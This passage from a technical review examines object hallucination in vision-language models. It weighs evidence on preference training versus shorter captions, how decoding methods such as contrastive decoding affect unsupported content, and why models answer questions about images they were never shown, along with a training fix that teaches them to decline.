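A cruder change that teaches the model nothing about images can therefore produce most of the improvement seen in three well-known models. Even asking the original model to describe the image "briefly" lowered its share of absent objects from 14.4% to 11.5%, while recall fell by only 1.5 points.

### Equal length is not equal coverage

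When Lee matched the number of words instead of recall, early stopping reproduced far less of the gain, only 0 to 24%. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's, so matching their length requires no early stopping, and the whole gain looks like better accuracy. But RLAIF-V names about two kinds of object in its 93 words, while the original model names about three. The original model reaches the same recall as RLAIF-V in only 52 words.

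A model can therefore mention fewer objects while writing as much as before. Matching descriptions by length misses this change. A model risks naming an absent object each time it names a new kind of object, so recall is the better control here. However, the extra words may describe colours or positions, which recall does not count.

Repeating real objects also improves a caption's standard score. A caption that mentions a real dog four times and an absent frisbee once has an error rate of 1/5, although one of the two kinds of object it mentions is absent. More than half of the object mentions in these captions were repeats. When Lee counted each kind once and combined precision and recall in one score, none of the four models was significantly better than the original, and CSR was significantly worse on the second set of photographs.

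Preference training did more than make the models stop sooner. Lee subtracted up to 10 from the stop token's score to make them write longer, but RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2 to 9% of their lost recall. Between 94 and 96% of the added object mentions repeated a kind of object already in the caption. For instance, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that had already mentioned the people and the cake. The original model's captions for the same images named about half of the objects that these models missed.

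Lee also checked whether the models had become better at telling real objects from absent ones. He measured how much each new model changed the log-probability of the object words in the original model's captions. RLAIF-V lowered it by 6.9 nats for absent objects and 2.7 for real ones. Most of this difference disappeared when he swapped in another image, so it depended on the image. With CHAIR-DPO, the difference was only 0.5 nats and stayed the same with the wrong image. RLAIF-V is therefore the best evidence that training can do more than make a model leave things out. However, its training added other models' judgements to the original captions, so the improvement cannot be credited to the objective alone.

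The study covers one base model, one prompt and greedy decoding, but other studies also find this trade-off. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with six methods that change how they generate text, and found that lower hallucination came with lower object recall, visual coverage or detail. Similarly, Alvi and colleagues found that a method called VTI cut the share of captions with an absent object from 53% to 36%, but the captions were 18% shorter and the error rate per mention was no better.

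Some preference training may do better than this. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a version of LLaVA-NeXT trained on its own self-checks hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than the base model did at 40%. The length comparison might not reveal omissions of the kind Lee found, but the researchers also report comparable coverage.

### A correlation that depends on the scoring

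The link between length and hallucination has come into question. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI compared 14 vision-language models on 4,870 images, scoring every caption in two ways against three reference descriptions.

The first method takes the content words of a caption and counts those missing from the references as errors. By this measure, ranking the models by caption length gave almost the same order as ranking them by hallucination, with a correlation of +0.94. In the second method, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each caption into factual claims and labeled each one supported, unsupported or unverifiable. The researchers left out the unverifiable claims, such as remarks about mood. With this method, the correlation between length and hallucination was −0.018.

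Qwen3.5-4B's captions show why word overlap and the judge disagree. They averaged 5,229 characters and included many words from the model's written-out reasoning, such as "identify" and "analyze". Word overlap counted these words as hallucinations and ranked the model last of the 14, with a precision of 0.31. The judge did not count them and ranked it first, at 0.88. InternVL3.5-4B wrote a seventh as much text but made 13.3 claims per caption, not far below Qwen's 18, which suggests that Qwen's word-overlap score largely reflected padding.

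The criticism of word overlap is convincing, but the zero correlation is less certain. DatologyAI's table gives the same value, −0.018, for the agreement between the two scoring methods, which could be a copying error. The judge never saw the images, although the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts against the images by hand. It may also have been too lenient. *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that language-model judges accept about 96% of valid outputs but catch fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Such a judge could hide real differences between models.

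The result also does not overturn the experiments on stopping, and DatologyAI's researchers acknowledge this when they leave image-based studies open. CHAIR counts only objects, not words like "analyze." A correlation across different models is also weak evidence of what happens as one model writes more. In text-only question answering, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers were longer than correct ones even when a language model judged them.

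DatologyAI also trained two 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in how their training data was selected. The model trained on curated data wrote captions that were 59% shorter and contained 1.98 hallucinated mentions each instead of 2.45, a drop of 19%. Per character, the shorter captions contained twice as many hallucinated mentions, because the longer ones had more padding. Despite these figures, the researchers conclude that the model improved by saying less and that its accuracy per character was about the same.

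With precision of 0.833 and 0.815, the two models made roughly 12 and 13 checkable claims per caption. About half of the 19% drop in false claims per caption came from making fewer claims, and half from getting more of them right. Both models were trained with the same loss, so the curated data account for both changes.

### A shorter caption without a stopping rule

Yue and colleagues worry about captions that are too detailed, whereas Jain and colleagues object that most are too thin. Captions in the COCO collection average 10 words, and cross-entropy trains a model to copy their omissions along with their words. Their alternative, SimLoss, uses the photographs and discards the captions. A frozen model turns each image into a vector, and a small added network turns the captioner's internal state into another. For image i in a batch, the loss is

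−ln [exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ exp(s_ij / τ)], summed over all the images j in the batch

Here s_ij is the similarity between the vector for image i and the captioner's vector for image j, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. The captioner lowers the loss by keeping the details that distinguish one photograph from the others. Jain and colleagues tested the trained captioner on 400 images. A judge model measured precision by rating the claims in each caption, and recall was the share of multiple-choice questions about the image that could be answered from the caption alone.

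| Captioner | Words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unmodified | 348 | 0.788 | 0.600 |
| PAPO, trained with masked images | 182 | 0.791 | 0.595 |
| FeedQuill, trained on caption scores | 164 | 0.797 | 0.597 |
| CapMAS, checks claims in five stages | 190 | 0.847 | 0.600 |
| SimLoss | 115 | 0.849 | 0.599 |

SimLoss cut the captions to a third of their length and raised precision by six points without lowering measured recall. Shorter length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because PAPO and FeedQuill halved the length and gained less than a point. But the equal recall scores for captions of 115 and 348 words are ambiguous. The longer captions may be mostly padding, or the questions may be so easy to guess that the scores don't reflect what the shorter captions leave out.

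This is some evidence that an objective other than likelihood can improve captions, but the improvement could also come from the frozen image model, which supplies information the captioner did not have. Jain and colleagues did not train the same captioner on the same photographs with ordinary likelihood, which would have helped separate the two explanations. It is also unclear why the captions became shorter, since the loss contains no words and no stop token.

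## What the choice of decoding method adds

Any decoding setting can change a model's output without changing the model, as Lee's early-stopping test did with LLaVA's captions. The evidence indicates that decoding contributes to unsupported content but doesn't cause most of it. If it did, developers could remove most of that content by changing a setting, and the training loss would matter much less.

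### Four words and two photographs

Suppose a model is captioning a photograph of a table with a spoon and a bowl but no fork or laptop, and has so far written "A plate of food with a". If the photograph is bright, the model gives "spoon" a probability of 0.50, "bowl" 0.30, "fork" 0.16 and "laptop" 0.04. If it is dim, the language prior has more influence, and the model gives "fork" 0.50, "spoon" 0.30, "bowl" 0.16 and "laptop" 0.04. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable words, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p.

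| Decoding | Chance of an absent object, bright photograph | Chance of an absent object, dim photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1.5 | 28% | 50% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 20% | 54% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 17% | 52% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 7% | 69% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0% | 63% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Favouring probable words protects the bright caption but makes the dim one worse. Top-p sampling helps both slightly by removing "laptop", but it keeps "fork".

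Beam search compares longer stretches of text, so its choice of a word depends on the words that follow. Suppose that, for the bright photograph, the best continuation has a probability of 0.25 after "spoon", 0.30 after "bowl" and 0.90 after "fork". The combined probabilities are then 0.125 for "spoon", 0.09 for "bowl" and 0.144 for "fork". A search that keeps two candidates drops "fork" at the first step and writes "spoon", while a search that keeps three writes "fork". A wider search can therefore add an error, as it did for the captioning system Att2In.

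### Removing the tail that likelihood training leaves

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, gave a reason for cutting off improbable words that starts from the training loss. They treat a model's next-word distribution as a mixture:

model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution

The smoothing distribution is nearly uniform over the vocabulary. Likelihood training encourages smoothing because it heavily penalises giving too little probability to a word that occurs, and a model trained on most of its text only once must leave some probability for words it has not yet seen in a given context. If λ is 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, each word that could not really come next gets a probability of about 0.2/50,000, or 0.000004. Together, these words account for nearly one draw in five.

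Truncation tries to undo this smoothing by keeping only the words that the true distribution allows. On this view, out-of-place words appear because the loss leaves probability in the tail and the decoder draws from it. One bad word can also lead to more. Hewitt and colleagues mixed a uniform distribution into a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once the model drew a bad word, its text turned to nonsense, because its training data had no examples of what follows such a word.

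Cutting in the wrong place loses good words. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes "was" and every other alternative. Hewitt and colleagues proposed a cut-off that falls when many words are plausible:

cut-off = the smaller of ε and √ε × exp(−entropy)

People found long documents generated with a suitable ε (about 0.0009) more plausible than those from top-p sampling. This doesn't show that the documents were more accurate, since false statements can also be plausible.

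Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each of which is, for simplicity, one token. Each date has a probability of 0.0027 and the cut-off works out at about 0.00008, so all 365 dates stay above it, including the 364 false ones. The mixture explains stray words like "laptop" much better than false facts, because it assumes that any word with a substantial probability is a legitimate continuation.

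### Errors that survive greedy decoding

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which removes chance, so comparing it with sampling gives a rough measure of how many errors chance adds. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 500 COCO photographs in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. Switching from sampling at temperature 1 to greedy decoding lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 57.4% to 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 31.2% to 22.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 33.5% to 29.4% for InternVL3-8B. These are relative reductions of about an eighth for LLaVA and InternVL and just over a quarter for Qwen, so most of the error rate remained without random sampling.

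Text models also invent facts under greedy decoding. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for lists about made-up subjects, such as the manga drawn by a nonexistent artist. Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15% of the requested answers, and larger ones invented more than 30%. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that once a model has started on an invented answer, it can give the next token a very high score even when it is internally uncertain. No setting in the table above would reliably avoid a false token with a probability of 0.95.

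A better search for the most probable text doesn't solve the problem either. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output. That output was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences translated into German. The exact search scored 2.1 BLEU. Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3, partly because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

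A translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a full translation can be less probable than an empty one, which needs only the end-of-sequence token. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.7, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more probable than that, although sampling would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts. Stahlberg and Byrne considered the higher probability of empty translations a serious fault in the model. They cite some earlier researchers who blamed likelihood training one token at a time for it.

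Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, replied that even a perfectly trained model can behave this way. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a small share of the training data consists of ten useless outputs. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as the useless ones make up less than a third of the data. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a useless output then becomes the most probable one when useless outputs make up more than about 8 parts in 10³⁰ of the data.

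Sampling has the opposite weakness. If one word in ten in the training stories contains a random spelling error, the most probable story still has no errors. But 100-word stories sampled from a perfect model will have ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 will have none.

Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output of the base model LLaMA-7B was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions fine-tuned on full responses, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When they searched smaller translation and story models for the most probable output of a fixed length, the results were nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient. The empty-translation result is therefore weak evidence against the likelihood loss, since noisy data could produce it even in a model that fit the data perfectly. But it does show that an output's probability is a poor guide to whether the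 input supports that output.

### Fewer loops, more inventions

Greedy decoding often makes a model repeat itself, which is one reason developers add randomness. Ivgi and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy using 95 questions whose answers are lists, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. They asked for 25 answers each time, although no question had more than 15 correct ones. As they raised the temperature, Pythia-12B repeated itself less, invented more answers and gave fewer correct ones.

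The design explains part of the increase. A list of 25 colours for the Olympic rings must contain at least 20 wrong or repeated entries, so a model that repeats less will usually invent more. The design does not explain the loss of correct answers as easily. In later work on images, Bendre and colleagues' three models all similarly named absent objects in more captions under sampling than under greedy decoding. Verine and colleagues' finding that lower temperatures usually raise precision is also consistent with these results.

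### Subtracting the prediction made without the image

Contrastive decoding tries to remove the language prior while the model writes. In its usual form for images, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the image, the prompt and the text so far, and record each token's score, z.
2. Run it again with a degraded image, or with no image.
3. Combine the two: new score = (1 + α) × z(with the clear image) − α × z(with the degraded image or none).
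4. Discard every token whose original probability is less than β times that of the most probable token. A common value of β is 0.1.
5. Turn the new scores into probabilities, choose a token, add it to the text and start again.

When α = 1, the new probability is proportional to the square of the original probability, divided by the probability without a clear image. In the dim photograph, suppose the model without a clear image gives "fork" 0.70, "spoon" 0.15, "bowl" 0.10 and "laptop" 0.05. Step 4 removes "laptop". After rescaling, "spoon" has 49%, "fork" 29% and "bowl" 21%, so greedy decoding now writes "spoon".

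The subtraction can also penalise a word that the language prior correctly favours. For a photograph that contains a fork, a model might give "fork" a probability of 0.80 with the image and 0.90 without it, and "spoon" 0.15 with the image and 0.05 without it. The subtraction then lowers the odds of "fork" over "spoon" from 5.3:1 to 1.6:1.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, use the text alone for the second run. One version fixes α at 1, and another, NoLan-Plus, adjusts it at each token:

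α = 0.8 × [1 + tanh(1/γ)]

Here γ is the average of the two KL divergences between the predictions with and without the image, and α runs from 0.8 to 1.6. The method is meant to subtract more when the image changes the prediction little. On POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B got wrong, the KL divergence from the prediction with the image to the one without it averaged 0.46, compared with 1.20 on questions it got right. At the reported average divergences, however, the adjustment would be small, with α at 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for right ones.

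On POPE's adversarial questions about photographs from the GQA dataset, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA's accuracy from 75.1% to 81.2%. An earlier method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds noise to the image, reached 76.1%. On 96 open-ended questions, NoLan-Plus reduced the hallucination rate from 76% to 68%.

Ren and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from language priors, partly because LLaVA's image encoder correctly classified 83% of the objects that LLaVA had got wrong. Their precision and recall figures undermine this test, because they imply that about 82% of those objects were in the photographs and LLaVA had missed them. Always answering "present" would therefore have scored almost as well as the encoder. When the objects were absent, the encoder was wrong about 85% of the time.

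*CRoPS* subtracts two predictions, one made with only the least important parts of the image and the other made without the image or the most important words of the text. The weight on the second prediction grows as the caption gets longer, to offset the image's fading influence. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 57.0% to 39.5%, while recall rose from 75.0% to 76.3%. For Qwen2-VL, the share fell from 33.2% to 26.9%, and recall fell by less than a point.

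### Gains from other sources

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that the reported success of contrastive decoding has little to do with hallucination. Under greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on COCO's random POPE questions from 87.1% to 88.6%, but it also raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that says "no" too often becomes more accurate if it shifts towards "yes". On GQA's adversarial questions, where LLaVA already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised that share to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

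VCD pushes answers towards "yes" because the model mostly answers "no" when the image is noisy, and VCD subtracts that prediction. Yin and colleagues got similar gains from methods unrelated to the image. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave 87.6% on the COCO questions, and changing close decisions to "yes" gave 89.6%, which beat VCD.

When researchers use sampling as the baseline, the cut-off in step 4 can produce a gain by itself. In one example, LLaVA is asked about a phone that isn't there and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, which rules out "yes", so sampling always gives the same answer as greedy decoding. On GQA's adversarial questions, the cut-off alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and full VCD reached 76.4%.

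Ren and colleagues also used sampling as their baseline. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B appear below, next to Yin and colleagues' results for the same model with greedy decoding.

| POPE questions | Sampling | NoLan-Plus | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.3% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| COCO, popular | 81.9% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| COCO, adversarial | 79.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1% | 81.2% | 80.9% |

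The results come from separate studies, but their sampling baselines on GQA agree to within a point. Greedy decoding appears to reproduce nearly all of NoLan-Plus's gain on these questions. Sharpening explains the gain better than a shift towards "yes" does, since NoLan-Plus and greedy decoding both answer "yes" to about 39% of the random COCO questions. If the text-only scores were equal for all the candidates, subtracting them with α = 1 would be the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. On a set of open-ended questions, NoLan-Plus cut the average entropy of LLaVA's predictions from 4.19 to 0.79.

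Bendre and colleagues extended the criticism to captions. With VCD, 57.2% of LLaVA's captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, almost the same share as with plain sampling. When they replaced VCD's subtraction with random noise that contained no information about the image and kept the same cut-off, the share fell to 51.4%. Greedy decoding gave 50.0%. SID, another contrastive method, gave 51.8% with its real subtraction and 51.5% with noise.

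These controls are convincing for VCD and SID, but the noise test used only LLaVA, and neither critical study tested NoLan or CRoPS. CRoPS is harder to dismiss because its 39.5% is about ten points below Bendre and colleagues' greedy result for the same model, and the two studies' sampling baselines are nearly equal. What it subtracts also matters. In a test with one subtracted prediction, removing the most important words gave 43.2%, while removing the same number at random gave 50.7%. If any disturbance were enough, random removal should have worked equally well. CRoPS still needs a direct comparison with greedy decoding, which its published results do not include.

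Some methods also score better because the captions they produce mention less. In the CRoPS tests, ClearSight, which adjusts how the model attends to the image, cut the share of Qwen2-VL's captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 33.2% to 13.5%. But recall fell from 68.1% to 38.2%, and the share of object mentions that were wrong rose slightly, from 8.0% to 8.7%.

### Information that decoding cannot supply

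An ordinary decoder uses only the model's final scores. Contrastive decoding also subtracts scores from a second run on a degraded input, which can cancel useful information. Bendre and colleagues trained simple classifiers on LLaVA's internal states and could tell, from the eighth layer onwards, whether an object was present. The degraded run carried much of the same information, so subtraction cancelled what the two runs shared. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes".

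Editing a model's internal states during generation can use some of the information that the final scores leave out. Alvi and colleagues add a fixed direction to LLaVA's internal state whenever the state looks poorly connected to the image, and they intervene more readily when the previous prediction was uncertain. The share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image fell from 53% to 29%. A fixed threshold that intervened equally often gave 30.5%, so varying the threshold helped only a little. The share of object mentions that were wrong fell much less, from 15.3% to 13.6%, which suggests that part of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects.

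None of these methods can recover a fact that the model never learned. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays, greedy decoding has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and so does sampling at any temperature. Comparing the prediction with one from a degraded input would not help, because neither contains information about which date is correct.

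## Why vision-language models answer about images they were not shown

A vision-language model can describe in detail an image it was never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions on 20 subjects, from retinal scans to floor plans, and sent them to models without images. One example was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They used GPT-5 to classify a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. All the frontier models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

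The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed the right anatomical features for its answer. In another test, Asadi and colleagues falsely told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered it.

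The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Most of the frontier models reached 90–100% when prompted to base their statements on the visual evidence. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same instruction to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, along with black or unrelated images, and its rate fell from 44.7% to 31.2%. Instructing it to answer directly and without explanation raised the rate to 89.9%.

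*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples. These rates are shares of all samples, including those with the right image, which cannot count as mirages. If a quarter of the samples had the right image, as in Ahmed and colleagues' closely related test, the models produced mirages on 76–100% of the blank and unrelated images. A separate program that checks how well the image matches the question cut the mirage rate to 7.5%.

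### Correct answers without an image

Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four frontier models on six standard image benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them. Random guessing among five options would score 20%. The prompts required the model to choose an option, so these scores measure how well the models can answer from the text alone, not how often they would abstain if allowed to.

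Much of the information that the text provides about the answers is specific to each benchmark. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A vision-language model trained on such questions could also lower its loss substantially by learning the patterns in the text.

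To see how much the images contributed, the researchers removed every MicroVQA question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. On the remaining 240 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, and two Gemini models scored 22.1% and 23.2%. The selection made these questions harder than average, but scores this close to random guessing suggest that the models got little from the images.

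In another test, GPT-5.1 received questions without their images under two prompts. The first was the usual benchmark prompt, written as if the image were present. The second included a statement that the image had been removed and a request for a best guess with a reason. The model was less accurate with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it was more accurate with the usual prompt in 23 subjects, less accurate in 5 and equally accurate in 2.

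GPT-5.1's score dropped when it was told that the image was missing, which is hard to explain by ignorance alone. It had the same question, options and knowledge both times, so if it had only been making its best guess without the image, its score should not have dropped. The drop suggests that the model answers differently when the prompt implies that there is an image, using cues that it does not use when told the image is missing.

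Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes of operation. A simpler explanation is the added sentence itself. It asked the model to guess "based on your knowledge" and to justify the guess, which may have discouraged the model from using patterns in the benchmark that it could not easily defend. The comparison covers only one model and one wording.

### Text shortcuts and imagined pictures

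*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that mirages arise in two ways. Sometimes the model can work out an answer from the text alone, so it ignores the image. In other cases, the text only suggests what the picture probably looks like, and the model forms an internal representation of that picture and answers from it.

Researchers compared the answers that two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, gave with and without the image. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as genuine if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. They reworded each question four times to find pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question produced both labels. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal state.

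On radiology questions, these classifiers were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that used only the words of the response. Classifiers that used the difference between the internal states with and without the image reached 96–97%. The labels depend on how much the response changes when the image is removed, which makes this last result less impressive.

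The evidence for two mechanisms comes from differences between benchmarks. For Ovis, the text of a question raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but lowered it by 0.41 on the radiology questions. The model still gave mirage-like answers about radiology, and Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest it was imagining the scan. They call this a hypothesis because they did not alter the model's internal states to see whether its answers changed. A model with a strong tendency to answer could also guess poorly from the text without imagining anything.

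### What it costs to ignore the image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training objective. They start with how much a model's loss increases when it ignores the image. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Even a perfect model has a loss of H(A|Q,V), the entropy of the answer given the question and the image.

A model that ignores the image has to use the same probabilities whenever it sees the same question. Its best choice is the frequency of each answer to that question, and its loss is then H(A|Q). Subtracting the two gives

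extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. It also equals the average forward KL of the best text-only model.

Suppose that the answer is yes or no and the image always settles it, so that H(A|Q,V) is zero. If the text alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, ignoring the image costs

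−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats

A model that answers from the text alone has a loss of 0.06 nats if the text predicts the right answer 99% of the time, compared with 0.69 nats if the text doesn't help. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less a model gains by learning to read the image.

Likelihood training favours a model that uses the image whenever the image adds information, because ignoring it raises the loss, even if only slightly. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that training selects a model that ignores the image. They suggest that training tends towards such a model because the language model has already learned so much from text before it sees any images.

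If this penalty explains mirages, models should answer without the image most often when the image improves accuracy least. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from ten domains. Images raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on scanned documents but by only 1 point on expert medical questions. Without the image, the models explicitly declined 43% of the document questions and 3% of the medical ones. Across the ten domains, models tended to answer without the image less often where it improved accuracy more (correlation −0.87).

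However, the type of question may explain that pattern. The medical questions were multiple choice, while nearly all the document questions were open-ended. The correlation was −0.07 among multiple-choice questions and −0.05 among open-ended ones. A list of options may lead a model to pick one regardless of what the image contributes.

### Inputs that training leaves out

A model that reads every valid image perfectly can still produce mirages, because the loss does not determine its response to blank or wrong images that never occur in training. Ahmed and colleagues add an assumption about how a model fills this gap. They suppose that it averages its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

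p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

Suppose that 80% of the training images paired with questions about chest fractures show a broken rib and 20% show a broken collarbone. With no image, the model would answer "rib" 80% of the time. This would explain why invented diagnoses lean towards disease, since people tend to collect and ask about scans that show something notable. It also fits Ben-Levi and colleagues' idea of an imagined picture. But the loss does not imply that the model averages over training images in this way, and the lean towards disease is only indirect evidence that it does.

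### Teaching the model to decline

Their remedy, TIDE, trains the model in two stages. The first teaches the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model to match each question with its own image rather than with four others. The second presents each of the 3,000 training questions four times, with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain, for a total of 12,000 examples. The model learns to answer when shown the right image and to decline when shown any of the other three.

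For the test, they used 1,000 other questions from the same ten domains, each with the same four kinds of image. They trained ten models, some more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. A judge model read each response along with a caption of the image the tested model had received, so it did not count an accurate description of a wrong image as a mirage.

Before training, the models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the black and wrong images. After training, they did so on 2.9% to 18.1%, and the rate fell in every configuration. The judge was too strict, marking mirages in 39.0% of a sample where people marked them in 24.6%. But when people rated one model's answers, its rate still fell from 39.4% to 11.8%.

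The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four seeds show which cases were hardest:

| Input | Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, another domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can detect a black rectangle without using the question, but to reject another patient's chest X-ray it has to detect that the details do not match. The improvement came with false abstention, where the model declines a question despite having the right image. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four seeds. InternVL3-8B did worse in one run, declining 44.3% of the questions with the right image, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

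Much of the variation in mirage rate between seeds comes from how readily the model declines. For one version of Qwen, lowering the score of the first token of its refusals reduced false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%. When the researchers adjusted two seeds to the same rate of false abstention, the gap between the seeds' mirage rates fell from 8 points to less than 3.

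The training also transferred to new material. When the researchers left one domain out of the second stage, the mirage rate on that domain averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% with all ten included. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed within a point of its original level.

### The examples or the objective

The second stage uses ordinary cross-entropy, the loss that Ahmed and colleagues hold responsible for mirages. They also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with this loss on different sets of examples, keeping the other settings fixed, and tested it on 500 questions:

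| Training examples | Mirages, all invalid images | Black | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, another domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right and wrong images | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
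| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Models trained with the same loss had mirage rates from 6.1% to 96.4%, depending on their training examples. This is strong evidence that missing training cases cause mirages. Training on black images eliminated mirages only for black images, and learning to decline unanswerable questions about valid images barely carried over to invalid ones. Kang and colleagues found that in text, too, "I don't know" examples helped only if they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge.

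The second row also shows that ordinary likelihood training can make mirages more common. Further training on valid images more than doubled Qwen's original rate of 44.7%. Part of the increase may come from the style of the training answers, which had a median length of three tokens. The instruction to answer directly had a similar effect without any training.

Ahmed and colleagues also proposed a new loss designed to rule out models that ignore the image. For each candidate image v, it uses the score

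advantage(v) = ln p(answer | question, v) − ln p(answer | question, blank)

and the loss is −ln of the right image's share after a softmax over the candidates' scores. With five candidates, a model that ignores the image gives each of them a share of one fifth, so its loss is ln 5, or 1.61. They prove that no such model can minimise the ordinary loss and this one together, provided that the image carries some information about the answer.

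Training a model with this contrast alone lowered the mirage rate only slightly, from 75.9% to 71.8%, in an earlier version of the study with a less lenient judge. The model did become better at using images. On 64 training questions, the share for which the right image scored highest rose from 75.0% to 93.8%. But the model still answered without images because the contrast, like the ordinary loss, does not train the response to a blank image. The blank term in the formula is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out in the softmax.

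The proof does not cover the first stage of TIDE, which uses a different contrast based on the similarity between the question and the image. On its own, this stage raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In the earlier study, the second stage alone lowered the rate to 9.7%, and running the first stage before it lowered the rate to 9.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results point to missing training cases at least as much as to likelihood, since the reverse KL would leave the same cases untrained.

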